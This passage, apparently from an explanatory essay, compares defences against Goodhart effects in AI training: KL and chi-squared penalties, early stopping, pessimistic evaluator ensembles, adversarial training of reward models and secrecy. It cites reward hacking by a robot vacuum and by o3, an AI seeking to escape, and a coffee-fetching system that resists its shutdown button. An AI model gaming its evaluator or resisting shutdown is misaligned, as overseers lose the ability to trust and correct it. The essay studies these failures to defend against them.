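With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the square root is 0.6. If the proxy has risen by 1, the true value has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 9, the square root is 1.8, so a rise of 1.5 in the proxy does not guarantee any rise in the true value. To use this bound, the designer has to know the correlation, and the policy must not do anything that the base policy would never do.

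The divergence in this formula covers the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, because small changes in action can add up. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on its price. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. The distinction between situations and actions disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

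The researchers tested the penalties in several settings. The table gives median true scores over five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher scores are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
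| Pandemic rules | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |

Any penalty was far better than none. In the traffic and glucose settings, the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement possible from training on the true goal. In the pandemic setting it achieved only 11%, so staying close to the base policy can mean losing most of the possible improvement. For the language model, the two penalties were nearly equal. These figures somewhat overstate how well every method performs, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true score. A designer who could measure the true score that easily would have less need of a proxy.

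### Knowing when to stop

An owner can also let the search run freely but stop it early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A goal is a direction in this space, and a policy's score depends on how far it lies in that direction.

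Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most θ. If training changes the policy in a direction at an angle φ from the proxy, that direction is at most φ + θ from the true goal, and the change can't do harm as long as φ + θ is below 90°. The designer can't see the true goal, but she can measure how fast the score rises for each unit of change in behaviour, which is proportional to cos φ. She should therefore stop when cos φ falls below sin θ. If θ is 30°, she should stop when a unit of change raises the score by less than half as much as a move straight towards the proxy would.

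The rise slows because policies run into limits. At first, training can move straight towards higher scores. When it reaches a limit, such as the policy already taking a particular action every time, training has to turn and move along that limit, which may take it away from the true goal.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops training as soon as any goal within the angle θ might suffer, even if nearly all such goals would still benefit. The designer must also estimate θ, and if the estimate is too low, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

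Early stopping is useless against an outside attacker, who decides when his own search ends. If he can alter the score instead, he can make the angle larger than the designer believes.

### Pessimistic scores

Hardening the measure means changing the score so that errors are less likely to win. One way is to score each option by the worst it might be worth. Karwowski and colleagues did this for all goals within an angle θ of the proxy. They split a policy's point into a part that lies in the proxy's direction and a part at right angles to it, which has no effect on the proxy score but might matter to the true goal. The policy with the best worst case is the one with the highest value of

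proxy part − tan θ × remaining part.

Suppose θ is 30°, so that tan θ is about 0.58. A policy with a proxy part of 10 and a remaining part of 8 scores 10 − 4.6 = 5.4. A policy with a proxy part of 8 and a remaining part of 2 scores 8 − 1.2 = 6.8, so it ranks higher on the pessimistic score despite its lower proxy score. The method protects against any goal within the angle, whether the goal arose by accident or an opponent chose it. Like an uncertainty set in robust optimization, the angle has to be wide enough to include the true goal.

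Designers who don't know such an angle can train several evaluators and treat disagreement as a warning. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out heavy-tailed errors, though he thought real independence very hard to achieve. Averaging only a few evaluators can make things worse. With one evaluator and the rare 100-point flaw, a search of 1,000 candidates ends in a flawed one 63% of the time. With two evaluators whose flaws are independent, a flaw in either adds 50 points to the average. That is still easily enough to win, and the chance of ending in a flawed candidate rises to 86%. With ten evaluators, a single flaw adds 10 points, and the search almost certainly finds one.

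Taking the lowest score works much better. A candidate then wins unfairly only if it triggers flaws in both evaluators. If the flaws are independent, one candidate in a million does this, so the search of 1,000 candidates finds one 0.1% of the time.

But evaluators that learned from similar data probably share some flaws. If one candidate in 10,000 fools both, the search of 1,000 picks a flawed candidate about 10% of the time, and a search of 100,000 almost always does. Adding more evaluators with the same weakness won't change this. One trick got Liu and colleagues' writing model past three different judges, so using more evaluators isn't necessarily safer.

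Pessimism also rejects good options. If each of ten evaluators wrongly gives a low score to 1% of good designs, and their mistakes are independent, taking the lowest score rejects nearly 10% of good designs. Evaluators probably make this mistake most often with unusual designs, because they have seen few like them, and unusual designs are often what the owner was searching for.

An ensemble has the same strengths and weaknesses against an adversary, except that the adversary will look for flaws its members share even where those flaws don't produce the highest score. A spammer, for instance, only needs a message that every filter lets through.

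### Attacking the evaluator first

Developers can also search for an evaluator's errors before optimizing against it. For a reward model, they could train a second language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly but another judge scores poorly. They would then retrain the reward model with these answers added as bad examples, and repeat the attack. This is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used on image classifiers.

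The method should help against both optimizers and adversaries, because both exploit answers that the reward model overrates. But it protects only against searches about as strong as those the developers tried. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 1,000, and training against the attacks fixes 99% of these errors. A search of 1,000 answers will then find an overrated one about 1% of the time instead of 63%, but a search of a million will still almost always find one.

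It also depends on the judge that decides which answers are bad. If that judge shares a weakness with the reward model, the attack will miss the answers that exploit it, and the optimizer may later find them. Even a perfect judge may not be enough, since adversarial training left Go programs vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack.

### Why a secret score doesn't stay secret

Schools, lenders and search engines often keep the details of their scoring rules secret. This can work with people. In the Kenyan experiment, telling participants how an ordinary rule worked reduced its performance by 23%. Secrecy keeps honest applicants from finding out what they should improve, but it also slows cheating. Someone who applies for a loan once a year and hears only yes or no will learn very little about the rule.

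An AI system in training gets far more information about its evaluator than a student who sits an exam once. Suppose an examiner secretly rewards 30 of 1,000 possible features of an essay, such as long words or an opening quotation. The student can't tell which ones from a single exam. A training process can change one feature at a time, compare the scores and keep whatever scores better, even with no information that hidden criteria exist. If each change has a separate effect and there is no noise, it will find all 30 after about 1,000 comparisons. Real evaluators are noisier and more complicated, but real training runs also involve far more attempts.

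A score that supplies the training signal therefore can't be the kind of secret that Kerckhoffs's principle allows, because every use leaks a little information about it. A hidden evaluator can stay informative if developers keep it out of training and use it rarely. But if they test 20 versions of a model and release the one with the highest score, they still select for the evaluator's errors as strongly as a best-of-20 search would.

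### Storing a hash instead of a password

Hardening a measure still leaves something to attack. The alternative is to stop relying on an assumption that an attacker could make false. Coral, a security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI, does this with stored passwords. Amber wants to encrypt the password file and hide the key, but the computer has to be able to decrypt the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so.

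Coral would store only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled string that is easy to compute but that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file can't log in by typing a stolen hash, because the computer would hash it again and get something different.

Amber's method improves little if she uses a chain of up to seven keys, each encrypting the one before, because the chances of stealing the keys aren't independent. Someone who has found a way to read one hidden part of the disk can probably read the others, and the code that hides the fourth key may itself contain the bug that lets him in. Ensembles of evaluators have the same problem, since seven judges offer much less than seven times the protection if one trick gets past them all.

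Hashing still relies on the assumptions that nobody will find a way to reverse the hash and that users won't choose passwords like "password", which a thief can guess and hash for himself. Coral therefore still stops people from reading the file. She also adds random characters to each password before hashing it, which is called *salting*, so that a thief can't use one list of hashed common passwords against every user. But she wants one main defence that should hold by itself, because she thinks an intern at an intelligence agency could break twenty amateur codes applied one after another in an afternoon. The drawbacks of her method are small. For example, a website that stores only hashes can't remind users of a forgotten password and has to let them set a new one.

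Removing an assumption protects against optimizers as well as attackers. If the robot vacuum cleaner had been built without a reverse gear, it could not have learned to exploit the flawed bump count by driving backwards, though it would have got stuck in corners more often. Yudkowsky makes a similar suggestion for advanced AI. When told that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very quickly overnight, with nobody watching, he answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer had checked its progress. It could also use only methods that its operators had approved, instead of avoiding only those they had forbidden. This would delay the use of good new methods, and operators would need to understand a method well enough to approve it.

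### Not searching for a way out

The broader rule behind this suggestion is that designers should never put themselves in conflict with the system they build. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* applies this rule to an AI system that isn't ready to use the internet. The designers should first try to build a system that wouldn't go online even if it could, and then disconnect its computers anyway. If the system is looking for a way to get online, disconnecting it works only if the designers have thought of every route it might find.

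Arbital compares the disconnection to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they don't plan on a meltdown. If an AI system ever tries to escape, its designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed, even if the barrier held. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, traced an early alert to a test and saw no need to stop the test.

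Many penalties look wasteful by this standard because they work against the score, but they can help. A developer who trains a model towards a flawed score and adds a KL penalty to hold it back has built something like Arbital's toaster with a small refrigerator inside. Still, *Correlated Proxies* shows that a model trained with both can be better than the original and much better than one trained without the penalty.

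Nobody knows how to follow the principle in general, and Arbital calls implementing it a major open problem. For example, a system whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody presses its shutdown button. If the designers add the goal of keeping the button in place, the system will still have an incentive to stop people from pressing it. If they add the goal that people press the button whenever they wish to, it will have an incentive to keep people from wishing to. If they add the goal of shutting down when someone presses the button, it may first build another system to fetch the coffee. They could try to stop it from representing the button, but the button is part of the world, and a system that is good at understanding the world will tend to notice it.

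The principle also can't do much about outsiders. Even a bank that avoids building machines that would try to rob it can't stop burglars from wanting its money. It can only leave them less to steal, as the password hash does.

### Wanting the grade or wanting the garden

The principle counts against a common picture of AI systems, in which an agent proposes plans and tries to get the highest grade from an evaluator. For example, a landlord might send an inspector to grade two gardeners. Ann wants a high grade, and Ben wants a healthy garden. As beginners, both water the plants. Then Ann learns that the inspector never looks behind the shed and gives higher grades after a good lunch, so she hides the dead plants there and cooks the inspector lunch. Ben could learn the same things, but he would have no reason to use them because they wouldn't help his plants.

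A simpler task wouldn't solve the problem. If Ann only had to grow one tomato, she would still look for the easiest way to convince the inspector that she had. A cleverer inspector might not solve it either, if Ann gets cleverer too. People usually hope that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, but this is less clearly true when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to get past him.

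The proposal is to build agents like Ben. This proposal is about what the finished agent wants, so developers might still use grades in training to give it an interest in the garden.

One objection is that training on grades may produce Ann anyway. Wherever the inspector makes exploitable mistakes, Ann gets higher grades than Ben, and training keeps whoever gets the higher grade. METR's tests of o3 show this danger, since the model could say what its users wanted but still went for the score. The proposal needs either an evaluator with few exploitable mistakes during training or a way to shape an agent's aims without relying on its grades. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

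Ben's own judgement is also fallible. If he compares a million plans and picks the one he thinks best, he will tend to pick one he overrates, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's firms overrated the projects they chose. He isn't trying to fool himself, though, and he will want to know if the plants start dying. A gardener who considers three or four plans will seldom make a terrible mistake this way. But a powerful AI system might consider far more, so the proposal still needs limits on the search.

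### Which defences serve both problems

| Defence | Against an optimizer without hostile aims | Against an adversary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Works if the trusted distribution is safe | Works even if he controls the score, but not if he controls the distribution | Seldom finds what people would hardly ever do |
| KL penalty | Works for light-tailed, independent errors | Weak, since rare disasters can become common | Less improvement from training |
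| Chi-squared penalty | Works if the designer knows the correlation | Stronger than KL, but he may spoil the correlation | From slight to most of the possible gain |
| Early stopping | Works if the designer can bound the proxy's error | None | 10% to 44% of reward in simulations |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Works until the search reaches shared errors | The same, but he looks for shared errors | Rejects some good options |
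| Adversarial training | Works against searches of about the strength tested | The same | More training and judging |
| Secrecy | Fails if the system trains on the score | Helps if he gets few attempts | Honest people get less guidance |
| Removing an assumption | Works | Works | Some useful options |
| Removing the conflict | Would work, but nobody knows how in general | Helps only with systems the designer builds | Unknown |

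Some of these defences combine well. A designer can use a pessimistic ensemble to rank a quantilizer's actions without weakening the guarantee, because the quantilizer's bound holds for any score. Even if the ensemble has an undiscovered flaw, a one-in-a-million disaster still happens at most once in 10,000 choices on average. But if the system makes 10,000 choices a day, that bound allows an average of one disaster a day.
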